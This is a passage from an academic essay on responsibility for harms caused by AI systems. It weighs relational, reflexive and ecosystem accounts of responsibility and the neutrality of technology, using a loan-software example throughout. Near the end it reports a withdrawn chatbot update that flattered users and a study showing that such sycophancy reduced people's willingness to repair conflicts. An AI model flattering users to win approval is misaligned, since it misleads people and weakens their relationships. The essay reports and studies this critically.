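Coeckelbergh and Susienka both look for a person who made a decision or should have made it, but sometimes there is no such person. House prices, credit records and the data that companies sell may together keep a neighbourhood poor, even if every bank, buyer and data seller follows the accepted rules. Young (2006) argued in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that social processes like these create obligations of justice between the people they connect. Many philosophers had thought that only people living under a common constitution had such obligations.

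Young contrasted her "social connection model" with a liability model of responsibility. As Young set out the differences, her model:

- does not isolate perpetrators
- judges the background conditions in which people act
- looks forward more than back
- treats responsibility as essentially shared
- lets people discharge it only through collective action

On this model, the bank's developers would have needed to do more than correct their own code, because other lenders' software would still draw on the same records. Karl-Otto Apel's co-responsibility is also shared, but it starts from taking part in argument rather than in a structure.

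People bear this responsibility to different degrees. You On AI's *The Social Connection Model of Responsibility* lists the four factors Young used to distinguish these degrees: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. A large credit-scoring company has far more power over lending than a junior programmer. Borrowers in richer areas may have the privilege of cheaper loans. Residents of the poor neighbourhood have the strongest interest in change, and a professional body for software engineers may already be able to organise its members. The obligation falls on everyone who takes part in the structure, so it can include the refused applicant. Young was allocating political work rather than blame, and people who suffer from an arrangement often have good reason to join in changing it.

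Shared responsibility can also obscure fault. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* praises Young's model for directing Americans towards abolishing what it calls the "war machine", including the country's network of military bases. But it objects that the model plays down their culpability as a political collective for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. Similarly, a company that knowingly sold discriminatory software might play down its own fault by saying that everyone is responsible for unjust lending. It is therefore safer to use Young's model alongside liability than in place of it.

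### Care, community and trust

The feminist ethics of care, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, starts from people's dependence on one another. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, describe a carer who becomes absorbed in another person's interests and sets her own projects aside. The other person needs to respond to the care but not return it. The carer acts from love and inclination more than from duty. This kind of care suits a parent better than a developer, who will never meet most of the people a system affects. A developer can still pay attention to what particular people need, even when no contract requires it. Other feminists, including Patricia Hill Collins, also asked who holds power in such relationships.

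Abeba Birhane brought several of these ideas to AI in a 2021 paper on algorithmic injustice. In *Experiencing AI and the Relational 'Turn' in AI Ethics*, Branford (2023) traces her approach to Afro-feminist theories of knowledge, the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, and enactive theories of cognition, which explain thinking through how a creature interacts with its surroundings. Birhane thinks people become persons through other people, rather than through individual rationality, so nobody can judge how a system treats them without knowing their history and who has power over them.

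According to Kwak and Stefflbauer, Birhane wants developers to start with the experience of the people algorithms are most likely to harm, and to keep reassessing what is fair to them. This takes more work than adjusting the mathematics of a finished model. Kwak and Stefflbauer think developers can do it because they already follow accessibility standards for people who would otherwise struggle to use a website. They could likewise treat the people most at risk from an algorithm as part of its audience.

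Ubuntu, a philosophy and social practice, holds that people are bound up with one another, and in some versions that a baby becomes human only through contact with others. Sabelo Mhlambi proposed it in 2020 as an ethical and human rights framework for governing AI. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, use it to criticise the European Union's approach to "trustworthy AI", which treats trustworthiness as a property of systems that developers can design and test for. They regard trust as a moral relationship, in which one person accepts being vulnerable to another and expects honesty and respect in return. A patient who relies on diagnostic software trusts the doctors, developers and regulators behind it. People with experience of surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that passes every test.

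Amugongo and colleagues want developers to build long relationships with communities, involve them from start to finish, and record whom they consulted and how those people's values entered the design. They cite Cornelius Ewuoso's finding that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for trust in opaque medical AI. They prefer "respect for persons" to the usual principle of respect for autonomy because they consider the latter too individualistic. Following Thaddeus Metz, they distinguish people who have agency from people who lack it, and hold that others have different responsibilities towards each group but must respect the dignity of both. They illustrate their principles with examples from healthcare and education, but only a trial could show whether patients or pupils came to trust a system more and whether that trust was justified.

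The relational case doesn't require treating the machine as a moral subject, although some philosophers argue on relational grounds that machines have moral standing. Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, also draws on Ubuntu and feminist philosophy, and insists that people and organisations, not the artefact, must take responsibility. She thinks ethical AI makes them responsible for more, including the decision to use AI at all.

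### Actors and forums

An applicant with a good claim but no power cannot make a bank justify its decision. Mark Bovens addresses this problem in his theory of accountability by examining the actor, the forum to which the actor must account, and the relationship between them, as well as the content of the account. The bank may face several forums at once, such as a court, a regulator and an auditing group. Maranke Wieringa applied this approach to every stage of a system's development in a 2020 review of research on algorithmic accountability, which Kwak and Stefflbauer discuss. Designers may have to justify a choice before release, and users may later have to justify relying on the system.

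A regulator acting as the forum could be satisfied by a confidential report from the bank and close the case without telling the applicant anything, leaving him unsatisfied. Kwak and Stefflbauer describe the people affected as a forum themselves, entitled to respond. But a group of refused applicants cannot fine a bank, and the two writers concede that enforcing such frameworks is still more an aspiration than a fact.

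### Individuals, groups and communities

Suppose the software has refused loans to five hundred people in the same neighbourhood, and the bank gives each of them honest reasons. This might satisfy Coeckelbergh, but nobody has answered for the harm to the neighbourhood, where shops are closing and families are leaving. Now suppose the bank instead negotiates with the residents' association and pays for a community centre. The association is content, but each applicant still has no loan and has been given no reasons.

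Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Kwak and Stefflbauer include among the analytic versions of relational ethics, people must be able to justify an action to others on grounds that no one could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own objections count, so the decline of the neighbourhood matters only through the objections each resident can raise. If people are who they are through their communities, as Ubuntu holds, counting only these objections could leave out part of the harm. But individuals are easier to identify than communities. Amugongo and colleagues define a community by its social ties, whether its members share a place, religion, ethnicity or practices of solidarity. The applicant may belong to several communities that want different things from the bank. Young does not have to choose between them, since everyone in the structure shares the responsibility, but for the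 same reason her model does not identify anyone who can accept or reject an answer.

Kwak and Stefflbauer also object on political grounds to analytic versions, in which they include the work of Watson, Scanlon, Darwall and Bovens. They argue that these versions focus on individual actors inside Western companies and institutions and assume that everyone has equal moral status, while Western technology disproportionately harms communities in the Global South. They support this with Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice. People need shared concepts to understand what has happened to them, and those with power in politics, law, academia and journalism create most of these concepts. Someone harmed by an algorithm might therefore have every right to appear before a forum but lack the words to make it understand the complaint.

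Part of this charge fails. By equal moral status, Scanlon means that others ought to treat people as equals, so evidence that companies do not is a reason to insist on equal treatment. Fricker's point is harder to answer, because a forum can treat everyone who comes before it equally and still recognise only complaints that fit its own categories. The charge about institutions is often fair too. A bank's national regulator, for example, may have no duty to people abroad who labelled the data for the bank's software. Young's argument that obligations of justice can cross political borders is one reply from within Western political philosophy.

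Kwak and Stefflbauer want to keep the analytic work. They think its definitions of harm and responsibility can help policymakers, and that Birhane's approach is better suited to describing what communities can demand. They also note that Birhane overlooks some social and patriarchal hierarchies that African ethicists are still contesting. Amugongo and colleagues draw a similarly broad contrast between communal African societies and competitive Western ones, though they acknowledge Western communitarians such as Michael Sandel.

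### Which claims are legitimate

A man on a wealthy street might resent his bank for lending to a family of another race and demand an explanation. The loan affects him, he has been a customer for years, and his resentment is sincere. His claim is still not legitimate, so a relationship and a sincere demand are not enough to make a claim legitimate. Branford supports the turn to relational ethics but acknowledges that it still has to specify what it should seek to do and how.

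Strawson thought that people could criticise particular attitudes from inside the practice of blame, but that the practice as a whole neither needed nor allowed a justification from outside. Quigley, in *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, argues that internal standards may be enough, and compares blame to humour, where no external standard determines what is funny. Relying on internal standards is less reassuring if those standards are unjust. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* reports Ciurria's argument that people tend to see members of marginalised groups as less rational than others and yet more blameworthy. Strawson associated blame with taking someone seriously as a person, so on his account one would expect people seen as less rational to be blamed less.

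Strawson has an answer to the man on the wealthy street. The man demands regard for himself and denies it to the family, much like the moral solipsist, and people can object to this from within the practice. But the answer works only if the family's claims count. Strawson wrote that the demand for regard covers everyone "as we now think", which suggests that people once applied it to fewer people. Relationships alone cannot explain why they extended it to others, since slave owners had relationships with the people they enslaved.

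Other relational accounts also need a further standard. Coeckelbergh writes of people who "rightfully" demand an explanation, so he must mean more than that a decision affects them, because a rival bank that loses customers is affected too. Young's model applies to unjust structures, so anyone who uses it needs to know which structures are unjust. Bovens's account needs a standard for the forum, which could be a corrupt court.

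Critics of Ubuntu say that people have used it to justify patriarchal, heteronormative and nationalist practices. Kwak and Stefflbauer connect this with Ubuntu's rise in the 1980s, as southern African countries moved towards majority rule. Ubuntu evoked a time before colonialism and offered solidarity to divided societies, but it also made some older hierarchies look like ideals. A council of elders might dismiss a woman's complaint about an algorithm because it disturbed the community's harmony. Amugongo and colleagues could defend her by appealing to the dignity of every person. A communitarian might add that she has dignity because she is capable of relationships. But she would have that dignity whatever her actual relationship with the council, so that relationship cannot be what makes her claim legitimate.

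The objection defeats the idea that relationships are sufficient, but the case for answering to people does not depend on that idea. Someone may be entitled to ask for reasons even if their complaint is unjustified. If a bank refuses an applicant with large unpaid debts, he may have a bad complaint, but the bank still owes him its reasons, which could show him that he has no case. The right to ask also has limits, since the bank should not tell a curious neighbour why it refused the applicant. To set those limits, a relational theorist needs principles of privacy, fairness and equal standing. Scanlon's test might supply some of them, though people who believe that communities have claims of their own will find it too narrow.

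Theories that begin with control and knowledge need such principles just as much. If the head of lending controlled and understood the decision, she is the right person to question, but it does not follow that refusing people because of their neighbourhood was wrong.

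## The reflexive case for taking responsibility and questioning its terms

An applicant can be entitled to an answer even when nobody seems to owe him one. Suppose the bank's developers tested the loan software for bias and found none, the head of lending relied on their tests, and the software later began refusing people from one neighbourhood. The developers and the head of lending can all truthfully say that the refusals were not their fault, and it would be unfair to blame them. But the applicant might well think less of them if they said this and did nothing else.

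Reflexive accounts of responsibility begin with what people in this position can do themselves, such as taking on responsibility that nobody else could fairly assign to them.

### Moral entanglement

*The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* (Boll, 2024) notes that people take responsibility for accidents, other people's actions, historical injustices and what AI systems do. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) compares the developers of AI systems to parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, everyone expects the parents to apologise, see whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up, even though they did not do it. Parents who only disapproved of the child, as a diner at the next table could, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

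Goetze calls the relationship behind this expectation moral entanglement. It arises when a person cannot tell how far their own agency is involved in what someone or something else has done. For example, parents shape a child's character, but the child acts independently. Someone can even be entangled with a past self. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and Goetze thinks the driver cannot be sure what he might have done differently.

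Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and the reward function, adjust the settings and decide when training is complete. Their profession also puts them in the best position to foresee and correct harm. Goetze concludes that they must take responsibility for harm even if they are not to blame, by doing much of what a guilty person would have to do. If an autonomous drone kills a girl who was talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie, the people who built, authorised and used it owe her family an apology, an explanation and, if possible, compensation. The developers might also change the system and review how they build such systems, or drop their military contracts and campaign against these weapons.

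Goetze prefers entanglement to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they are not at fault but leaves open how anyone should regard them morally. Professional codes assign the duty to developers because developers are well placed to act, but Goetze thinks this does not by itself explain why they owe it. Entanglement relies on expectations people already have of parents, pet owners and employees.

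The strength of the duty is harder to settle. Goetze thinks it depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity, so parents usually owe more for their children's behaviour than citizens do for their country's. By this measure, a developer who sees programming as a vocation would owe the refused applicant more than a colleague who sees it as just a job, even if they wrote the same code. It would be fairer to consider how much each contributed to the system and what each can do to repair the harm.

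People who only use a system can be entangled with it too. *Teachers' Busywork, Moral Entanglement, and the Automation of Responsibility*, a 2026 paper by Tollon and Michał Wieczorek, is about moral entanglement in teaching. A teacher who lets software grade essays did not build the software, but a pupil with an unfair mark will still go to the teacher.

### Taking responsibility at will

Goetze relies partly on David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), which distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. Enoch argued that people may be able to make themselves responsible for something by an act of will, and may sometimes have a duty to do so. Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power. Promising is the familiar example, since promising to help a friend move house creates a duty that did not exist before.

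Maximilian Kiener asks whether people could close AI's responsibility gaps in this way. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons might do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander is not at fault, she cannot make blame appropriate by declaring herself open to it, any more than people can make themselves worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If she is at fault, others can blame her without the declaration.

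Kiener thinks people can take on answerability instead, either before or after the harm. Doing so may lead to further obligations to apologise, check on the victims and prevent a repetition.

Kiener's main argument compares this power to promising. David Owens holds that people can make binding promises because it is good for them to have some control over what others owe them. Someone whose friend has promised to help them move, for example, can insist on the help or release the friend. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest in someone owing them an answer. When someone does, victims can see that what happened was more than bad luck or a matter for an insurance company, and they have a say in what follows. Those who caused the harm also have an interest in being able to take on that obligation.

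Kiener limits the power to take responsibility to people involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility for the bank's refusals would seem to be insulting the applicants or drawing attention away from the bank. Taking responsibility matters more when the person was close to the outcome or made an important contribution to it. The loan officer was closer to the refusal, but the developers may have contributed more to it.

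Kiener argues that someone has to take responsibility even if people already have a general duty to help an applicant who needs an explanation. That duty does not give the applicant a claim on anyone in particular, and an apology makes sense only from someone who is responsible. Taking responsibility also gives the applicant a specific person to approach when dozens of people worked on the system.

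Kiener admits that people may not use this power, which would leave the gap open. He thinks they have a duty to use it if the harm is severe and nobody else could do so meaningfully, and cites Adam Smith's remark that people regard offering no apology or atonement as "the highest brutality". An employer could also make answerability a condition of a job. The bank could require its head of lending to answer to applicants for the software's refusals, whoever was at fault. She would then have a choice only when she accepted the post, and Kiener objects to the commander's blank cheque partly for that reason. He replies that explaining oneself is a much lighter burden than facing punishment. This is reasonable if the bank gives her the time and information to find out what happened, but otherwise she would have to answer for something she could not explain.

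Kiener (2025) has since developed this into a theory of "strict moral answerability". In *AI and Responsibility*, he also argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If so, many people could deal with the applicant, and taking responsibility is still useful, but for a different reason, because it would pick out one of them to do so.

### Apologies and selective responsibility

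A bank can say that it takes full responsibility without doing so. After a newspaper reports the refusals, the bank might say that it regrets any distress and remains committed to fairness. It would not have admitted doing anything or promised anything that the applicant could later demand.

If Kiener is right, someone who takes responsibility gives the victim a claim. The applicant can come back in a month and ask what the bank has found, and he can decide when he no longer needs an answer. If the bank only issues a public relations apology, it chooses what to apologize for, addresses the public instead of the applicant, and considers the matter closed when the newspapers lose interest. A bank that takes responsibility has committed itself if the applicant can hold it to its word, even if its motive is partly to save its reputation. A developer's remorse, however strong, gives the applicant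 nothing if the developer never contacts anyone.

Even a genuine commitment can be selective. The bank might take responsibility for a badly worded refusal letter, which is easy to fix, and say nothing about the neighbourhood. Goetze warns that computing professionals may accept praise for their inventions while deflecting demands to repair the damage. Goetze argues that the connection that entitles developers to credit for a system's successes also gives them duties when it does harm. A developer who accepts an award for the software's accuracy is therefore inconsistent if he denies responsibility for the refusals. Pointing this out may not change his behaviour if he benefits from the inconsistency.

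Other people take on too much responsibility. A conscientious junior developer may take the blame for a failure caused mostly by a manager's deadline. She was involved, so she can take responsibility for her part, but the manager should not let her take responsibility for his part too.

Cheshire Calhoun uses "taking responsibility" in a broader sense that doesn't require harm. In lectures published in *A social practice account of responsible persons*, she describes a responsibility taker as someone who at least sometimes chooses to do good things that others could not demand. Charities, clubs and academic journals rely on such people, and so do workplaces, where somebody has to volunteer for tasks in nobody's job description. A developer takes responsibility in this sense if she checks, without being asked, how the loan software treats different neighbourhoods. Calhoun would say that the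 developer's colleagues should be grateful to her.

Björnsson, in *Responsibility*, replies that people already expect more of one another than Calhoun supposes. If a man sees a stranger with an armful of groceries struggling to open a door and doesn't help because he doesn't care, others can fittingly be indignant with him. Nobody has to support any particular charity, but someone who never contributes to anything, despite many easy opportunities, also deserves some indignation. Björnsson allows people to give their own projects a lot of weight, as long as they also give enough to others over time.

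This answers selective responsibility better than an appeal to consistency does. Developers may choose which extra checks to make, but a developer who always finds a reason to make none has fallen short, even if each reason was acceptable by itself. Someone else would have to notice the pattern, because a person with a good excuse each time is unlikely to consider the excuses together.

### Examining the norms

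Everyone at the bank has so far assumed that lenders may sort people by predicted risk, and has asked only who is responsible for sorting them badly. Buddeberg thinks responsibility includes examining assumptions like this one.

She starts from the idea that people act for reasons in a world they share, so anyone who acts implicitly claims to be able to justify the action to those it affects. Those people can ask for reasons afterwards, and the agent should consider them beforehand even if nobody ever asks. But nobody can judge a reason without a standard. If the bank says that postcodes predict default, this is a good answer only if predicted default is a good enough reason to refuse someone. Such standards come from law, morality, politics and professional life, and people often leave them unstated until a case is new or doubtful.

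Her next step relies on Karl-Otto Apel. If standards determine what counts as a good answer, somebody must be responsible for the standards. Apel thought everyone is, because everyone belongs to a community of people who communicate. Its members are jointly responsible for discovering problems, getting people to discuss them and making sure somebody has the task of solving them. This co-responsibility comes before particular duties and is the basis for assigning them. It doesn't replace them, so the head of lending still answers for her own decisions. It also has no fixed authority, since any member can ask for reasons and judge the reply.

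Buddeberg then argues that people who share responsibility for the standards must ask whether those standards allow or create injustice, and change them if they do. Here she also draws on Young's social connection model. One of her examples comes from *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes workers, particularly in East Africa and South-East Asia, who prepare data for AI systems on very short contracts, for extremely long hours, and for pay at or below subsistence level. A bank could answer every question its applicants asked without mentioning these workers, because the applicants' norms of fair lending do not cover them.

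Buddeberg applies the same scrutiny to the European Union's AI Act, which aims to protect fundamental rights while promoting innovation. She regards the first aim as a matter of justice and the second as mainly economic, although some people argue that competition supports democracy and peace. The priority between them depends on circumstances, so people have to keep reconsidering it. They also have to consider how AI changes the way they see themselves. If software reads medical scans, for example, they have to ask whether doctors should remain free to overrule it and whether doctors will keep the judgement to do so. She thinks public debate should also settle what people should not want at all, and she includes AI with rights or responsibilities of its own. This reflexivity can lead people to improve a technology, slow it down or reject it.

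The first step is open to doubt. Buddeberg says that the demand for justification comes from the concept of action itself, not from outside. But she admits that people's actual motives often differ from the picture of action she relies on. A developer who kept postcodes in the model only because an earlier version had used them was not claiming that they were fair. He still ought to be able to justify using them, because the software affects other people's lives. But that is a moral premise, and someone who rejects it cannot derive it from the concept of action.

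Examining norms could also go on forever. The bank's critics judge its lending rule by a norm of fairness, someone can ask what justifies that norm, and so on. Apel tried to stop this regress by arguing that people who take part in an argument have already accepted certain norms, including that others may answer back, and cannot argue against these norms without relying on them. In *Reflective Responsibility*, Stahl discusses the similar argument that sceptics who say there is no truth contradict themselves, because their own statement could not then be true. He also warns that applying an idea to itself can cause serious problems, as classes that contain themselves did in mathematics. Apel's argument may show that the bank must not exclude applicants from the discussion, but it does not settle whether the bank may use postcodes.

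Tollon and Enrico Galvagni examine the concept of responsibility itself in *Engineering Responsibility in the Age of AI* (2026). In a talk, Tollon framed the issue as "amelioration or preservation", meaning whether to improve the concept or keep it. Goetze is closer to preservation, since Goetze criticizes rival solutions partly for introducing new practices instead of working from existing moral intuitions.

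### Reflection that changes something

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave reflexivity a more practical definition in their 2013 framework for responsible innovation. For them it means examining one's own activities, commitments and assumptions, aware that one's knowledge is limited and that others may see the issue differently. They ask this of institutions as well as individuals, and want scientists to consider moral responsibilities beyond the duties of their role. The bank's developers might realise that they had treated lending as a problem of predicting default, while people in the neighbourhood saw it as deciding who gets to own a home.

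The developers could realise all this and still release the software unchanged. Their reflection might even do harm if the bank cited it as proof of responsibility. Stilgoe and his co-authors guard against this by combining reflexivity with responsiveness, the capacity to change direction based on what people learn. Their framework also includes anticipation and inclusion. So before a team starts to reflect, it should know which decisions are still open and who can change them. Researchers have tested whether structured reflection in laboratories affects scientists' work.

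Buddeberg faces the same objection on a larger scale. She suspects that many people follow their personal interests rather than justice, and thinks that large technology companies increasingly control the public debate that is supposed to restrain them. Muldoon and his co-authors place their hopes in organised workers, international alliances and legal regulation. Buddeberg notes that governments tend to scale back even measures against better-known injustices, arguing that the local economy must stay competitive. But she argues that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, and that collective action at least keeps people aware of the problem. This is a good reason to protest even when the odds are poor, but people choosing between a public campaign, a strike and a lawsuit still need to know which is most likely to work.

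### Responsibility for the whole arrangement

Stahl's idea of meta-responsibility concerns how people's responsibilities fit together. He gives the example of software that detects financial fraud. Its developer is responsible for the quality of the work and for cleaning the training data, and may be best placed to see that the system could disadvantage people because of their race or gender. The developer's employer must comply with data protection law and provide working conditions in which the developer can do the job properly. A regulator sets requirements for the industry and answers to the government. If the employer sets a deadline that leaves no time to clean the data, the developer is still formally responsible for cleaning it but can't do so.

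Stahl calls such a network an ecosystem because its members compete, collaborate and affect one another in unexpected ways. Harm can result from the way the whole network works, but Stahl does not hold the ecosystem itself responsible for it. A subject of responsibility needs awareness, rationality, an understanding of its own position, the power to change things and the ability to respond to rewards and punishments. These are hard enough to establish in a human being, and Stahl thinks it unlikely that an ecosystem could reasonably count as having them. He has been more willing to treat organisations, and even machines, as responsible when doing so serves a purpose. A regulator can fine a bank and expect it to respond, but cannot do the same to a whole network of banks, programs, customers and laws.

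Stahl therefore calls an ecosystem responsible if it makes clear who is answerable for its systems and their effects. Meta-responsibility means coordinating existing responsibilities so that they support one another, rather than just adding another. This requires clear limits on the time, technology and places it covers. Members also need up-to-date technical, legal, social and ethical knowledge, and governance that can adapt to new developments. With good coordination, a loan officer at the bank who could not explain a refusal would know which developer to ask, and the developer would have time to look into it.

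Somebody has to coordinate, which raises the regress problem again. If the bank appoints an officer to oversee the arrangement, someone must be responsible for how well the officer does this, and someone else for that person. Stahl leaves open whether a responsible ecosystem needs a responsible subject of its own. The regress is a serious problem only if every overseer needs a higher one. People can also check one another in a circle. The regulator checks the bank, the legislature checks the regulator, and voters, who may include the refused applicant, check the legislature. This fits Apel's view that co-responsibility has no fixed authority. But when everyone is responsible for the whole arrangement, each person may assume that somebody else is watching it. It helps to give named people smaller tasks, such as finding out every three months how many complaints led to a change in the software.

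Relying on one kind of responsibility is also risky. Tollon's forthcoming paper, *Avoiding Responsibility Monoculture*, takes its title from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if a farmer plants a single crop. A bank that relies entirely on legal compliance will miss harms that the law does not cover, and one that relies on its developers' consciences will lose that protection when the conscientious ones leave. Combining several kinds of responsibility is safer, but it also gives people more opportunities to shift blame to someone else, so coordination becomes more important.

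An arrangement can also change the people who work in it. Stahl's *Reflective Responsibility* mentions self-fulfilling prophecies among the practical dangers of self-reference. If a bank assumes its developers care only about deadlines and watches everything they do, they may stop caring about anything else. Calhoun gives a reason to expect this. People feel insulted when others monitor them as if they could not be trusted with the basics, and they may lose the motivation to comply. She accepts that precautions can be sensible when the stakes are high, as they are in lending. The bank could test the software thoroughly without treating its developers as untrustworthy.

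Whoever designs the arrangement can also make it serve their own interests. A software supplier might propose that it answer for the quality of the code, the bank for how its staff use the scores, and the applicant for any mistakes in his records. Everyone would know who was answerable for what, so the proposal would seem to meet Stahl's definition of a responsible ecosystem. But the applicant would have to find mistakes in records he may never have seen. Stahl earlier demanded that everyone affected discuss who answers for what. That offers the applicant some protection, but only if he can reject the proposal as well as comment on it.

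## Whether an AI system is a neutral tool, a participant or neither

The supplier, the bank and the applicant could argue about who is responsible for the refusals without asking what the software is. Someone who accepts the neutrality thesis would call it a tool that people use well or badly. Others think it plays an active part in the decision, and some think people might owe it something. Whether the software is neutral is a separate question from whether it is a participant, because it can favour some people over others without being a participant in anything.

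### Bridges, harvesters and blueprints

Langdon Winner made the best-known argument against neutrality in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road network, built unusually low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, Moses wanted to stop buses from passing under them, which would keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, adds that an openly political restriction would probably have met opposition, while hardly anyone notices the height of a bridge.

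Historians dispute the story. Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that traffic rules already barred buses from the parkways. Heyndels thinks the argument still holds, because even an imaginary racist bridge would refute the claim that artefacts cannot embody values. This is logically correct, but it does not show how often real devices embody values.

Winner also describes a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers were trying to make farming more efficient, and they did it in a way that suited farms that were already large. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers. The loan software resembles the harvester more than the bridge, since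 nobody at the bank set out to keep a neighbourhood poor.

Pitt asks his opponents to take a blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses and point to the value. They could point to the clearance height, but it is one of many numbers on the blueprint, and nothing singles it out as racist. Miller replies that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. High bars that divide a city bench into separate seats might pass this test if their only real purpose is to stop homeless people from sleeping there.

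The bank's use of postcodes would fail Miller's test, because postcodes help predict default and the bank can offer that as a justification. Miller means the test only as a sufficient condition for carrying values, so the software could fail it and still carry them. Heyndels, who rejects Miller's reply to Pitt, objects that a list of a bridge's bricks and dimensions leaves out what the bridge is for. Heyndels also counts harmful functions that nobody intended, which would cover the harvester and the loan software.

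### Three kinds of bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. For example, an automated credit adviser is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, because a lender has good reason to consider payment records.

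Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three kinds of bias by origin:

- **Preexisting bias** comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes. The bank's records might reflect decades in which lenders avoided the neighbourhood.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the technology and how designers deal with them. An airline reservation system with a small screen can show only a few flights at a time, so the program's ranking affects which flights travel agents sell.
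- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers expected. The loan software might be fair in one city and unfair in another, where many residents are recent immigrants with no credit history.

Emergent bias comes closest to the neutralist's idea of a sound tool used wrongly, although developers can often foresee that a bank will use their product in a new setting. Preexisting and technical bias are already in the system when the bank buys it, so a loan officer who follows the instructions perfectly will still pass them on to applicants.

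### What the neutralist concedes

A neutralist's best reply is that all these values belong to people. Moses was racist, and calling his bridge racist is only a short way of saying so. Similarly, it was lenders, not the loan software, who once had an opinion about the neighbourhood, and the developers failed to notice its effect on the data.

This reply may be right about the word "value", but it removes most of neutrality's appeal to developers. If the values came from the software's designers, their work was open to criticism before any bank used the software.

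Miller thinks this account is incomplete, because values built into an artefact can outlast the people who put them there. Even if all the developers changed their minds and left the company, the software would go on refusing the same people until somebody changed it. Pitt also asks whose values an artefact could contain when people see it so differently. A university president may see a football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while a player sees a route to a professional career. Miller compares this to money. A five-dollar bill has its value because people share certain beliefs, but it is still a five-dollar bill if one person disagrees. Similarly, the bank may see its software as efficient and the applicant may see it as exclusionary, but both can examine the pattern of refusals.

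In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) rejects the view that artifacts are neutral but also doubts that designed properties can embody values. Tollon prefers to talk about affordances, the possibilities for action that an object offers someone. People can then criticise software by asking what it makes easy or difficult, and for whom, without deciding where its values are. If loan software makes it easy for an officer to refuse an applicant but hard for the applicant to appeal, its developers could change both.

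### Mediation and a flattering chatbot

Peter-Paul Verbeek's mediation theory, which builds on the work of Don Ihde, holds that technologies come between people and the world and shape both. One of Verbeek's examples is the ultrasound scan during pregnancy. It presents the fetus as a possible patient and the parents as people with a decision to make, so even doing nothing becomes a choice. Verbeek also thinks that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman.

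Miller sympathises with this approach but doubts it will convince a neutralist, because people experience the same technology differently. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger. Neither man's experience can settle how guns affect people in general.

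In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal may have weakened its protection against flattery. Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, included an experiment in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a model that did not flatter them. People also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use that model again.

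The experiment measured what people were willing to do, so it does not show how many of them later apologised. But it compared similar people using different models, so the difference came from the model and not from the kind of person who likes flattery. It also avoids the problem Miller raised. People who enjoyed the flattering model would probably not have called it a bad influence, so researchers who only asked about their experience could have missed the effect.

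A developer who rewards a model for pleasing people can expect some of them to behave worse as a result. People who see AI as a neutral tool can correctly point out that every participant was still free to apologise, but the developer remains responsible for choosing that reward, whatever users go on to do.

### Shared agency

None of this means the chatbot is to blame, but some philosophers do give machines a share in agency. Verbeek thinks that when one person shoots another, the agency lies in the gun and the shooter together, though he does not want to deny that human responsibility matters. F. Allan Hanson went further in a 2009 paper on "extended agency". He argued that if responsibility belongs to whoever carries out an act, then when a person and a machine act together, it belongs to the combination. On this view, the loan officer and the software jointly refused the applicant, since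 neither would have done it alone.

Attributing the refusal to the loan officer and her software together describes well how it happened, but is less useful to the applicant, who cannot question the two as a unit. A bank also combines people and equipment, but it has officers who can speak for it and assets that a court can take. The loan officer and her software together have neither, unless somebody arranges it. Their shared agency is a reason to investigate the design as well as the loan officer, which Johnson already recommended without holding computers responsible for anything.

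### The relational turn on moral standing

People might have moral obligations to a machine even if it can't be held responsible for anything, as they do to a baby. Philosophers usually decide whether such obligations exist by choosing a property that matters morally, such as the capacity to suffer, and asking who has it. David Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject this approach. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) summarises Gunkel's alternative as asking how a machine relates to people, rather than what it is, and describes Coeckelbergh as holding that moral status grows through social practices.

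One argument for this relational turn is that nobody can check whether a machine has an inner life, because a program can produce the same words as a conscious being without experiencing anything. A test based on experience might therefore never give an answer. Gunkel also draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that people must respond ethically to another person as someone radically different from themselves. Levinas had only human beings in mind, but Gunkel asks whether people could also owe this response to a robot.

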